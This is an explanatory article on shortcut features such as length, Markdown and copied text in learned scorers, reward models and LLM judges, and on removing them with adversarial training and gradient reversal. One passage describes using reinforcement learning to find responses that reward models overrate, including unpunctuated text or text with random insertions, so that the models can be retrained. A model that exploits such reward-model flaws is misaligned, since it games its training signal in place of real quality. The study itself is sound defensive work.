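# Adversarial training of automatic scorers against shortcut features

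## What is a shortcut feature in a learned scorer?

A learned scorer is a trained model that takes a text, or some other output, and returns a number meant to represent its quality. Developers use learned scorers to compare summarization systems, supply the training signal for a chatbot, or grade large batches of school essays when human scoring would be too slow or expensive. A shortcut feature is a property, such as length or the amount of copied text, that predicts human scores in the available data but does not itself make an output good. A scorer that depends on a shortcut feature can agree well with human judges while measuring something other than quality.

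Adversarial training is one remedy. While the scorer learns to predict quality, a second model (the adversary) learns to predict the shortcut feature from the scorer's internal representation, the list of numbers the scorer computes from a text before scoring it. The scorer also learns to make the adversary fail.

### Three learned scorers

Researchers long judged machine-written summaries with measures such as ROUGE and BLEU, which count the word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) explain in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* that two summaries can overlap heavily in wording while one is correct and the other is not. Reference-free metrics, such as FactCC, AlignScore and MiniCheck, check the summary against the source article instead, without a human-written summary. Some use an entailment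 model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. Others generate questions from the summary and answer them, or compute how probable the summary is given the source. These metrics are usually meant to measure faithfulness, which is whether the source supports what the summary states.

A reward model is a scorer that developers train on human preferences between responses and then use to train a language model. Its input is a prompt and a response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which a small linear layer added to an existing language model turns that model's final internal state into a single number. Reinforcement learning then adjusts another language model so that its responses get higher scores. A reward model's mistakes matter more than those of a metric that only reports results, because training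 will push the language model toward whatever the reward model overrates.

An essay grader predicts the mark that an expert would give. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) uses a public collection of about 24,000 argumentative student essays, each with an expert rating.

### How a scorer learns

The simplest training data are texts labelled with the scores they should get. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the labels. Essay graders learn this way. The labels need not come from people. FactCC's, for example, were generated automatically by applying a set of transformations to sentences from source articles.

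Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The marks now come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

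To turn pairs into a training signal, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers one response to another at σ(difference of their scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

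If the better response scores 2 and the worse scores 1, σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the scores gives σ(−1) = 0.27 and raises the loss to 1.31.

Only the difference counts, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.31.

This formula doesn't include the reason one response is better. Suppose the longer response wins in 70% of the pairs. A model that gives every response the same score has an average loss of log 2, or 0.69. A model that always scores the longer response 0.85 higher lowers the average to 0.61. Training will push the model toward this improvement, and length is far easier to detect than a sound argument. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models as exploiting surface cues that do predict the chosen response in the training data. The correlation goes unnoticed partly because it is not a labelling error.

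Human disagreement also helps hide a shortcut. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward models predicted the choices of labelers from their own training groups about 72% of the time. The invented length rule is right in 70% of cases, so it would look like a decent scorer next to these figures.

### Two levels of agreement with people

Researchers check a scorer against human judges at two levels. Example-level correlation measures how closely the scorer's scores track human scores on individual outputs. For example, researchers might score a few hundred summaries both ways, then compute a Pearson coefficient, which uses the scores' actual values, or a Spearman coefficient, which uses only their order. For essays, the usual counterpart is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large misses more heavily than small ones. According to *Exploration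 of Summarization by Generative Language Models for Automated Scoring* (2025), a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement with the human graders and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

System-level ranking accuracy is the share of system pairs that a scorer puts in the same order as human judges, based on the average score of each system's outputs. Guessing gives 50%. If people rate systems A, B and C at 4.6, 4.2 and 3.9, and a scorer gives them 0.81, 0.84 and 0.60, the scorer reverses A and B but orders the other two pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 67%.

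Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) proposed pairwise accuracy for machine translation in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, arguing that people mostly use a metric to decide which of two systems is better. The measure works less well when two systems are nearly tied. In their collection of 3,344 system pairs, the best metric, a learned one named COMET, agreed with human judges on 83.4%. It agreed on 96.5% of the 1,717 pairs where the human scores differed significantly, so much of the apparent error came from pairs that people could hardly separate either. A later variant, soft pairwise accuracy, replaces each yes-or-no comparison with a continuous measure based on statistical significance. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), it was the official system-level measure in the 2024 round of WMT, the main shared task for translation metrics.

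### When a predictor of quality is a shortcut

Agreement at either level depends on which outputs, or which systems, the evaluator collected. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) give an example in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. Judging the quality of a dialogue response is hard, but if the evaluation data consist of professionally written responses and ungrammatical nonsense, a simple grammar checker will do extremely well, even though it has no access to the remark being answered.

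Their definition makes this precise. Let H be the human score of an output, F the scorer's score, and S some attribute of the output, such as its grammaticality. S is a spurious correlate (in the terms used above, a shortcut feature) if it correlates with H in the evaluation data but not in a carefully constructed test distribution. A scorer F is spuriously correlated with S if two things hold:

1. F and H correlate highly in the evaluation data, but not in the test distribution.
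2. F still correlates with S in the test distribution.

A suitable test distribution for the grammar checker might contain polished responses that ignore the question and clumsy ones that answer it. Grammar would no longer predict the human scores on these responses, but the checker would still reward it.

S can meet its half of the definition whether or not any scorer uses it. For example, essay length predicts the marks examiners give, but it takes separate measurements to tell whether a particular scorer relies on length.

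The definition also depends heavily on the words "carefully constructed". In the collection of 24,000 essays, higher-scoring essays are generally much longer, though the ranges of length at different scores overlap substantially. Part of this link surely reflects quality, since a student who develops three arguments needs more words than a student who develops one. Yet a test set in which some essays are long only because the writer padded them would weaken or break the link, and length would then count as a shortcut feature, even though longer essays in an ordinary classroom are better on average. A test set could also break the link between score and a real part of quality, such as strength of argument, by including only essays whose arguments are equally strong. Whoever builds the test distribution must therefore already have a view of what quality is, which the definition does not supply,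 and must make quality and the suspected shortcut vary independently.

### Coverage and density

In summarization, the best-studied shortcut feature is overlap with the source. A summary that copies whole sentences from an article is unlikely to get the facts wrong, so summaries with more copied text tend to be more faithful. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) introduced two measures of copying, along with a collection of 1.3 million news articles and their summaries.

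Both start by finding the copied fragments. The procedure goes through the summary from its first word. At each position it looks for the longest run of words, starting there, that also occurs somewhere in the article. If such a run exists, it becomes a fragment and the search resumes after it; if not, the word counts as new. With n for the number of words in the summary and |f| for the number of words in a fragment f, the formulas are

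coverage = (1/n) · Σ |f|

density = (1/n) · Σ |f|²

where each sum runs over all fragments. Coverage is simply the share of the summary's words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the average, over the words of the summary, of the length of the fragment to which each word belongs. The square arises because a fragment of five words contributes the number 5 five times. Grusky and colleagues wanted the second measure because a summary can take nearly all its words from an article and rearrange them into a claim that the article never made. Coverage would stay high in such a case, while density would fall.

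Here is an invented source sentence: "The council voted on Monday to close the old bridge because engineers found cracks in two of its pillars." The table shows three possible twelve-word summaries of it.

| Summary | Fragment lengths | Coverage | Density | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the old bridge after engineers found cracks. | 3, 5, 3 | 11/12 = 0.92 | (9 + 25 + 9)/12 = 3.58 | yes |
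| The council voted to close the old bridge before engineers found cracks. | 3, 5, 3 | 11/12 = 0.92 | (9 + 25 + 9)/12 = 3.58 | no |
| The council will shut the old bridge, where inspectors saw damaged supports. | 2, 3 | 5/12 = 0.42 | (4 + 9)/12 = 1.08 | yes |

The first two summaries differ in one word, which reverses the order of events and makes one summary true and the other false. Their coverage and density are identical. The last summary is true but has less than a third of their density, so a scorer that relied on density would rank it below the false one. Durmus and colleagues call overlap spurious because it cannot separate faithful from unfaithful summaries that copy to a similar degree. Researchers call a summary extractive if it borrows heavily from its source and abstractive if it mostly uses new wording. A scorer that relies on density is likely to misjudge abstractive systems.

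### Three procedures called "adversarial training"

Papers on learned scorers use the phrase "adversarial training" for three procedures that have little in common beyond the name.

One way to try to remove a shortcut is to train the scorer on deliberately hard examples. Dziri and colleagues did this in 2021 with MNLI+Adv, a metric that checks whether a dialogue response agrees with an external text such as a Wikipedia article. They trained it on examples that a program had made difficult by altering the external text. Such training does not necessarily remove a shortcut. When Durmus and colleagues tested MNLI+Adv, its scores correlated more strongly with density than with human judgments.

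Another method is to search for outputs that a scorer overrates. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. Without anyone having to name the flaws beforehand, the search found odd failures in strong reward models, such as high scores for responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The researchers then built new preference pairs, with an ordinary response as the better one and the overrated response as the worse, added about 1,000 of them to the training data, and trained the reward model again from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks.

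Adversarial training changes the scorer's internal representation and can leave the training examples unchanged. Durmus and colleagues attached a density predictor to a faithfulness metric and reversed the gradient passing from the predictor back to the metric, so that training made density hard to predict from the metric's representation. This method requires someone to identify the shortcut feature in advance and have its value for every training example. A short program can compute these values for length or density.

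## How can you tell that a scorer relies on a shortcut?

To show that a scorer relies on a shortcut feature, researchers have to study the scores it gives. Correlations are the easiest evidence to get, because they need only existing scores and ratings. Testing the scorer on outputs where the feature no longer predicts quality gives stronger evidence. The best evidence comes from changing the feature in an output without changing the output's quality, and seeing whether the score changes.

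### Comparing the scorer with the bare feature

If a trained scorer can't beat a simple count, it may be doing little more than counting. Durmus and colleagues made this comparison for two faithfulness metrics, FactCC and DAE, using human ratings of summaries that 16 systems produced for CNN/DailyMail news articles. FactCC judges whether the article entails the summary, while DAE makes a similar judgment about each grammatical link between words in the summary. The table gives Spearman correlations over individual summaries.

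| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

FactCC and DAE both tracked density much more closely than they tracked human ratings. Density alone predicted those ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC did.

The dialogue metrics did no better. The bare features here were the length of a response and its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to a language model (GPT-2). Neither feature depends on the remark being answered. On the PersonaChat collection, a metric called USL-H correlated 0.496 with human ratings and 0.506 with length. On DailyDialog, DialogRPT, a metric trained on Reddit replies and upvotes, correlated 0.025 with human ratings and 0.359 with length. On TopicalChat, a simple combination of length and perplexity predicted the ratings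 significantly better than every trained metric in the comparison.

USL-H's correlation with length was 0.506 on PersonaChat but −0.208 on DailyDialog. A correlation depends on both the scorer and the data set, so it can change sign when only the data change. Readers should therefore be cautious about the other results.

### Why correlation alone proves little

The feature may correlate with quality. Copied text tends to be faithful, so even a perfect faithfulness metric would correlate with density on ordinary summaries. To judge whether DAE's correlation of 0.76 is too high, we would need to know how strongly true faithfulness correlates with density in the same summaries, and the human ratings give only a rough estimate of this.

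The ratings are rough because people make errors. Suppose each human rating H is the true quality T plus a random error. The reliability of the ratings, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, so ρ = Var(T)/Var(H). A perfect scorer would output T, and its correlation with the ratings would be

corr(T, H) = Var(T) / (sd(T) · sd(H)) = √ρ

where sd is the standard deviation. At a reliability of 0.5, a perfect scorer reaches only about 0.71. (The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for Spearman ones.)

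Noise in the ratings lowers a scorer's correlation with people but not its correlation with density, which a program computes without error. Comparing the two correlations is therefore unfair. Suppose that true quality correlates 0.75 with density and that the ratings have a reliability of 0.5. A perfect scorer would then correlate 0.71 with people and 0.75 with density, so it would wrongly appear to rely on density.

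A fairer test compares how well the scorer and the bare feature each predict the human ratings. Random errors in the ratings shrink both correlations by the same factor, √ρ, so no feature could beat a perfect scorer. In the example, density would correlate 0.75 × 0.71 = 0.53 with the ratings, well below the scorer's 0.71. These errors alone therefore can't explain why density predicted the ratings as well as DAE did. But the tie shows only that DAE is a flawed measure of faithfulness, not that it relies on density, because two measures can be equally flawed for unrelated reasons.

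The published figures allow a rough estimate of what DAE adds to density. If density's correlation with the ratings is also 0.38, then the partial correlation between DAE and the ratings, with density held constant, is

(0.38 − 0.76 × 0.38) / √((1 − 0.76²)(1 − 0.38²)) ≈ 0.15

So density could also explain most of DAE's agreement with people on these summaries. That is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but the same thing would happen if DAE detected real faithfulness and the faithful summaries in the collection were mostly the ones that copy.

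Rating errors may be systematic. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people who rate summaries without a reference summary favor longer ones and often disagree with each other. If raters reward length, a scorer that also rewards length will agree with them more, so its correlation with their ratings won't reveal the shortcut.

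Regression can separate some of these influences. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, studied metrics that compare a machine translation with a human reference translation. They modelled each metric's score as a weighted sum:

score = α · meaning + β · syntax + γ · word overlap + δ · morphology + error

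Meaning is a human rating of how well the translation expresses the reference. Syntax compares the grammatical trees of the two sentences, word overlap is the share of words they have in common, and morphology compares the grammatical forms of their words. All the variables are on a common scale, so their weights can be compared. On English translations from the 2015 to 2017 WMT competitions, BERTScore had a weight of 0.27 for meaning and 0.61 for word overlap. MoverScore had similar weights of 0.28 and 0.64. BLEURT, which is trained on human ratings, had weights of 0.48 for meaning and 0.30 for word overlap.

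This is better evidence than a plain correlation because the weight on overlap compares translations with equal human ratings. But translations with equal ratings may still differ in quality. If the ratings miss part of the meaning, the weight on overlap can reflect that part, because overlap correlates with meaning and is measured exactly.

### Looking where the feature stops helping

A scorer that relies on a feature should do poorly where that feature doesn't predict quality. Durmus and colleagues checked this by measuring system-level ranking accuracy, first on all 16 summarization systems, then on only those with an average human faithfulness score above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. Developers most want to compare these abstractive but faithful systems.

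| Measure | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, abstractive and faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |

Over all pairs, the trained metrics FactCC and DAE both look useful, although neither beats density. In the smaller group, the systems copy similar amounts, so density does little to identify the more faithful one. The accuracy of FactCC and DAE also falls there, to below the 50% expected from guessing. A metric that measured faithfulness independently of copying should have kept more of its accuracy.

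This result is harder to dismiss than a correlation, but the group is small. Sixteen systems form 120 pairs, and a subset of eight would form only 28, so a few reversals could change the percentages a lot. These systems also all have high human scores, so some of the pairs must be close to ties. Still, a metric that Durmus and colleagues trained to ignore density did better on the same systems, so ranking them was not impossible.

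Researchers can also look at the other extreme, where every summary copies from the article. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, collected 1,600 summaries from 16 systems that only extract sentences or parts of sentences. Coverage can't separate good summaries from bad ones here, because practically every word comes from the source. Yet annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. One summary includes a sentence beginning "That's why" about an expedition to collect rubbish from Mount Everest, but leaves out the sentence about the rubbish. As a result, it seems to say that the expedition is going because most climbers fail to reach the top.

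FactCC's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.05 with the annotators' overall judgments of these summaries, and DAE's had a correlation of 0.07. Low correlations would be expected if the metrics rely on copying, but they may also arise because both metrics examine small pieces of a summary, while most of these problems occur between sentences. Zhang and colleagues suspected in advance that the two metrics would miss them. Many of the problems were also milder than a false statement, such as a pronoun that no longer refers to anything. BERTScore had a correlation of 0.35 on the same summaries, so the annotators' judgments were at least partly predictable.

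Human votes can supply difficult test cases for reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set called Arena-StyleConflict, drawn from 140,000 human preferences between chatbot responses. It contains only pairs in which the voter rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists). A reward model that always preferred the longer response would get every pair wrong.

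The test contains only unedited chatbot responses. However, some voters choose the worse response by mistake, and a rule that keeps only votes against the longer response will also keep votes that mistakenly favored the shorter one. A reward model could therefore lose points for correctly preferring the longer response.

### Changing the feature or the quality alone

An experimenter can write test outputs that have the shortcut feature but are low in quality, or the reverse, rather than wait for such cases to occur. Kaster and colleagues followed their regression with such an experiment. Each test case had an original sentence, a paraphrase that shared few words with it, and a sentence that used nearly the same words but changed the meaning. A good metric should rate the paraphrase as more similar to the original.

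One test used 1,452 cases built from reference translations that professional translators had paraphrased as freely as they could. For each case, a program made a misleading sentence by shuffling the nouns of the original. "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California" became "Shark injures 13-year-old on dive lobster in California". After machine translation from German into English, the paraphrases had an average word overlap of 0.49 with the originals, and the shuffled sentences had 0.99. The metrics gave clearly higher scores to the shuffled sentences than to the paraphrases.

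The result was weaker on 100 cases from PAWS, a collection of English sentence pairs with high word overlap. For example, the two candidates might be "Quintiq bought Dassault Systèmes" and "Dassault Systèmes bought Quintiq". The metrics separated such sentences poorly but gave the true paraphrase a somewhat higher score on average. Overlap differed much less in these cases, at 0.84 for the paraphrases and 0.94 for the misleading sentences, so it had less influence on the scores. PAWS is a fairer test of meaning in one respect, because its misleading sentences are grammatical, whereas a reader can often guess what a sentence with shuffled nouns was supposed to mean.

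The reverse experiment uses minimal pairs, which differ in quality but are nearly the same on the surface. For *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022), annotators inserted one factual error into each of 889 summaries, making the smallest edit they could. In a summary about football transfers, an annotator replaced "homegrown players" with "foreign players". A metric is consistent on a pair if it gives the faulty summary a lower score. The table shows how often four metrics were consistent, first on 693 pairs where the researchers prescribed the type of error, then on 196 where annotators could choose it.

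| Metric | Prescribed errors | Freely chosen errors |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 59.5% | 48.0% |
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| DAE | 87.9% | 75.5% |
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 93.4% |

ROUGE-2 is a simple surface feature here, since it measures the share of two-word sequences in the summary that also occur in the article. FactCC did worse than ROUGE-2 in both columns.

The results for DAE are more favorable than its correlation with density would suggest. Some errors introduce words that are not in the article, which lowers the amount of copying and gives the error away. ROUGE-2 was consistent on 77.7% of these among the prescribed errors. It managed only 57.1% when the error used information from the article itself. DAE scored 88.9% and 87.4%. So it can notice a false statement when copying offers little help, even though its scores elsewhere rise and fall with density. (The two studies cite different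 versions of DAE, which may account for some of the contrast.)

Ma and colleagues also used ROC AUC to measure how well each metric separates faithful summaries from unfaithful ones across different articles. ROC AUC is the chance that a random faithful summary gets a higher score than a random unfaithful one, so guessing gives 50%. On the prescribed errors, BARTScore reached 60.1% and DAE 63.7%. Both metrics usually lower the score when an error enters a summary, but other differences between summaries change the score much more. Because a minimal pair holds those other differences constant, it can show that a scorer responds to quality but not how much it responds to length or copying.

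### How RM-Bench sets style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on responses that vary in both quality and style. The paper explains the need for this test with three responses about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave a correct sentence a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised the score to 4.66.

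The benchmark has more than 1,300 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, each with a better and a worse response. For general knowledge, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o write a correct answer, then got it to add factual errors, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used known solutions or automatic tests to pick a correct one and an incorrect one. The safety prompts test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.

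GPT-4o's answers are detailed and use Markdown by default. The researchers had it remove the Markdown to produce a plain version, then summarize the plain version to produce a concise one. This gives three styles of the better response and three of the worse response, which make nine pairings:

| | Worse response: concise | Worse response: detailed | Worse response: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
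| **Better response: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Better response: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Better response: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The better response has the more elaborate style in the Easy pairings and the less elaborate style in the Hard pairings, while the styles match in the Normal pairings. A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy on all three. One that always chose the more elaborate style would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. If it guessed on Normal, its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

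Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These are three of the 20 with the highest averages:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the highest average score, but it did worse than chance on the Hard split, where the better response was plainer. Its Normal score shows that it could often tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a lack of that ability cannot fully explain the Hard result. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did best on the Hard split. A high Hard score alone therefore doesn't show that a reward model ignores style. Its scores on all three splits have to be close to each other.

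Style seems to matter most where the content is difficult to judge. Skywork's Hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Accuracy was this low in code even though the detailed responses were only about a quarter longer than the concise ones, compared with almost nine times as long in general knowledge. But even the best reward models could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code, and a slight preference for style can decide a comparison when the scorer has little other basis for choosing.

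The Normal pairings don't match style perfectly. Among the detailed answers to general knowledge questions, the wrong ones averaged 406 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the right ones 351, so length can still affect the scores. Summarizing an answer can also remove useful explanation along with padding. RM-Bench always counts the correct response as better, so it tests whether a reward model scores correctness above everything else a reader might value.

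Liu and colleagues also tested language models trained with four of the reward models. Language models whose reward models had higher Hard accuracy on general knowledge depended less on style in a separate evaluation. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, RM-Bench results had a correlation of 0.55 with the trained models' performance (p = 0.07). This is encouraging, but four reward models are too few to establish the relationship.

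### Recent reward models and language-model judges

Reward models newer than those in the original RM-Bench study still rely on style. The untreated reward model in *Patterning in Practice*, built on Gemma 2 9B, scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, averaged over five training runs. *Patterning in Practice* cites the preference data as a likely source of the problem, because annotators in open data sets chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time. Training on such data turns this mild imbalance into a much stronger link between length and reward.

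Other recent measurements are correlational. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports the Spearman correlation between response length and reward on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, as 0.369 for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.267 for a Skywork model of the same size. The correlation may not all be a fault, because some longer responses may deserve their higher rewards. Researchers measure formatting in equally simple ways. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that mark bold text.

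A language-model judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to compare or grade outputs. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested several judges with two kinds of edited response. Expansion adds filler, so a judge should not favor the longer version. Truncation cuts a response short, so the longer version is better. A judge that always chose the longer response would pass the truncation test and fail the expansion test.

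All the judges were accurate on truncation (0.88 to 1.00), but they differed on expansion. The judges labelled Pro, Flash and Llama had bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where a positive score means a preference for the longer response. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned toward the shorter response at −0.12. Penalizing length would therefore reduce the bias of the first three judges but worsen Claude's.

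The value of such tests depends on how well the edits isolate the shortcut feature. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) had a language model change one surface attribute of a response at a time, such as length or an authoritative tone, and told it to preserve content and structure as far as possible, which is difficult to guarantee. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses an older set of GPT-4 rewrites that add rich formatting or references, and notes that the rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answer. If a judge scores such a rewrite higher, it may be responding to the formatting or to a better explanation.

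*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports the most reassuring figures. It tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Every judge had a verbosity bias below 0.011, and 17 were below 0.005. The study measures bias differently from *Judging the Judges*, so these figures don't show that judges have improved by a factor of 40. It also used one grading rubric and one fixed definition of a difference in length, and it warns against assuming that the bias would stay this small under other rubrics or tasks.

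## How does adversarial training remove a shortcut feature?

If tests show that a scorer relies on length or copying, developers can use adversarial training to try to remove that information from the scorer's internal representation. They can't simply delete it from the input, as they could drop the age column from a spreadsheet of job applicants, because every text has a length. The better the adversary predicts the feature from the representation, the larger the penalty on the scorer.

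### Encoder, scoring head and adversary

A neural scorer consists of an encoder and a scoring head. The encoder holds nearly all of the parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and turns a text into the internal representation h, usually several hundred or several thousand numbers. The scoring head, often a single layer, turns h into a score. The adversary is a second head that also takes h as input. Durmus and colleagues used Electra, a pretrained language model, as the encoder of their faithfulness metric.

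All three parts train on the same examples. Training adjusts the scoring head to reduce the scoring error, and the adversary to reduce its error in predicting the feature. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the scoring error and increase the adversary's error. After training, the developer discards the adversary, so the finished scorer takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

### The minimax objective

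Let L_score be the average scoring loss, such as the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model, and L_adv the adversary's average loss. The parameters of the encoder, scoring head and adversary are θ_E, θ_S and θ_A. The training problem is

min over θ_E and θ_S, max over θ_A, of: L_score(θ_E, θ_S) − λ · L_adv(θ_E, θ_A)

The adversary maximizes this expression, which means minimizing L_adv, because that term has a minus sign in front of it. The encoder minimizes the same expression, so it lowers L_score and raises L_adv. The removal strength λ sets how much weight raising L_adv gets relative to lowering L_score, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. The solution is a saddle point, where neither side can improve its result by changing only its own parameters.

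The penalty is only meaningful if the adversary keeps learning. Suppose the encoder flipped the sign of the part of h that encodes density. The current adversary would predict light copying where copying was heavy, and its loss would rise sharply, even though h contained as much information about density as before. A few more updates would correct the adversary. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, therefore treat the adversary's loss as a measure of the information in the representation only when the adversary has been trained optimally.

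The encoder gains nothing from sign flips against the best possible adversary. This adversary can always ignore h and predict the feature's average, so if its loss is half the squared error, that loss never exceeds half the feature's variance. The encoder reaches this maximum only when nothing in h helps the adversary predict the feature better than the average does. It could also reach the maximum by giving every text the same representation, which would make the scorer useless, but the scoring loss discourages this if λ is not too large.

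The effect of λ also depends on the scales of the two losses. A summary that consists of one copied 60-word passage has a density of 60, and the squared error in predicting it could be in the thousands, while the Bradley-Terry loss of an untrained reward model is about 0.69. With λ = 1, the scoring loss would have little effect on training. Developers can avoid this by rescaling the feature to a variance of 1 before training, but the right value of λ may still differ between scorers.

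### The gradient reversal layer

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. After each batch of examples, the software computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter rises, and moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. It works backwards from the output to the first layer, a procedure called backpropagation. If μ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, adversarial training needs these three updates:

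θ_S ← θ_S − μ · ∂L_score/∂θ_S

θ_A ← θ_A − μ · ∂L_adv/∂θ_A

θ_E ← θ_E − μ · (∂L_score/∂θ_E − λ · ∂L_adv/∂θ_E)

The updates for the two heads are ordinary gradient descent. The encoder's update has a minus sign before λ, and without it the encoder would learn to make the feature easier to predict. Standard training software minimizes a single loss for the whole network, so it can't produce this update on its own.

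Ganin and Lempitsky solved the problem with a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes h on unchanged in the forward direction. In the backward direction, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before the gradient reaches the encoder:

R(h) = h, but dR/dh = −λI

where I is the identity matrix. No real function satisfies both equations, because the derivative of h with respect to itself is I. Software allows it anyway, since the programmer defines the forward and backward calculations separately. The layer has no parameters to learn. With it, ordinary gradient descent on the sum of the two losses performs all three updates:

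```
for each batch of texts, human scores y and feature values s:
    p = share of training completed, from 0 to 1
    λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10·p)) − 1

    h     = encoder(texts)
    y_hat = scoring_head(h)
    s_hat = adversary(reverse(h, λ))    # forwards: h is unchanged

    loss = score_loss(y_hat, y) + feature_loss(s_hat, s)
    compute the gradients of loss       # backwards: multiply by −λ
    update encoder, scoring_head and adversary
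```

A later and longer paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), defines the layer with a factor of −1 and puts λ outside it, as a weight on the adversary's loss. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) does the same in a scorer for job applicants that hides gender. The encoder's update is the same whether λ is inside or outside the layer. But when λ is outside, it also scales the adversary's own gradient, so under plain gradient descent a small λ makes the adversary learn slowly.

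The signs are easy to get wrong. The combined formula in the longer paper has both a reversal layer and a minus sign before the adversary's loss. Software that followed it literally would train the adversary to predict badly and the encoder to help the adversary predict well. The 2014 formula adds the losses, as the loop above does.

The reversal layer comes from research on domain adaptation, where a model trains on one kind of data for use on another. For example, a developer might have synthetic images of house numbers with labels, but only unlabelled photographs of real ones. The adversary predicts which collection an image came from. If it can't do better than guessing, the part of the network that recognizes the digits receives similar input from both collections.

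There is a theoretical reason to expect hiding the difference between the collections to help, because an upper bound on the error in the new collection includes a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two apart. The bound also includes the error in the old collection and the combined error of the best single classifier for both, and hiding the difference may not reduce this last term. The bound applies to two collections, so it does not directly guarantee that hiding length or density within one collection will help a scorer.

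Ganin and colleagues show the mechanism in a toy problem. They drew 300 points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and made a second, unlabelled set by rotating a similar sample by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the first set correctly but made mistakes on the second. The same network with gradient reversal classified both perfectly. They also gave the ordinary network a predictor trained to tell the sets apart, but blocked its gradient from reaching the hidden units. This predictor roughly captured the rotation, while the adversary in the gradient-reversal network did not. The same comparison is useful for scorers, because an adversary's poor predictions are informative only if the same kind of predictor does well when the encoder isn't trained against it.

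### One update by hand

Let the representation be a single number, h = w1·c + w2·s, where c stands for content and s for the shortcut feature. In one example, c = 1, s = 2 and both weights start at 0.5, so h = 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. Each head multiplies h by 1, so both output 1.5. The scoring head's target is the score, 1, and the adversary's target is the shortcut feature, 2, so the scoring head is 0.5 too high and the adversary is 0.5 too low.

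If each loss is half the squared error and the head weight is 1, the gradient of each loss with respect to h equals the error. Multiplying the error by c gives the gradient for w1, and multiplying it by s gives the gradient for w2.

| | w1 (content) | w2 (feature) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the scoring loss | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gradient of the adversary's loss | −0.5 | −1.0 |
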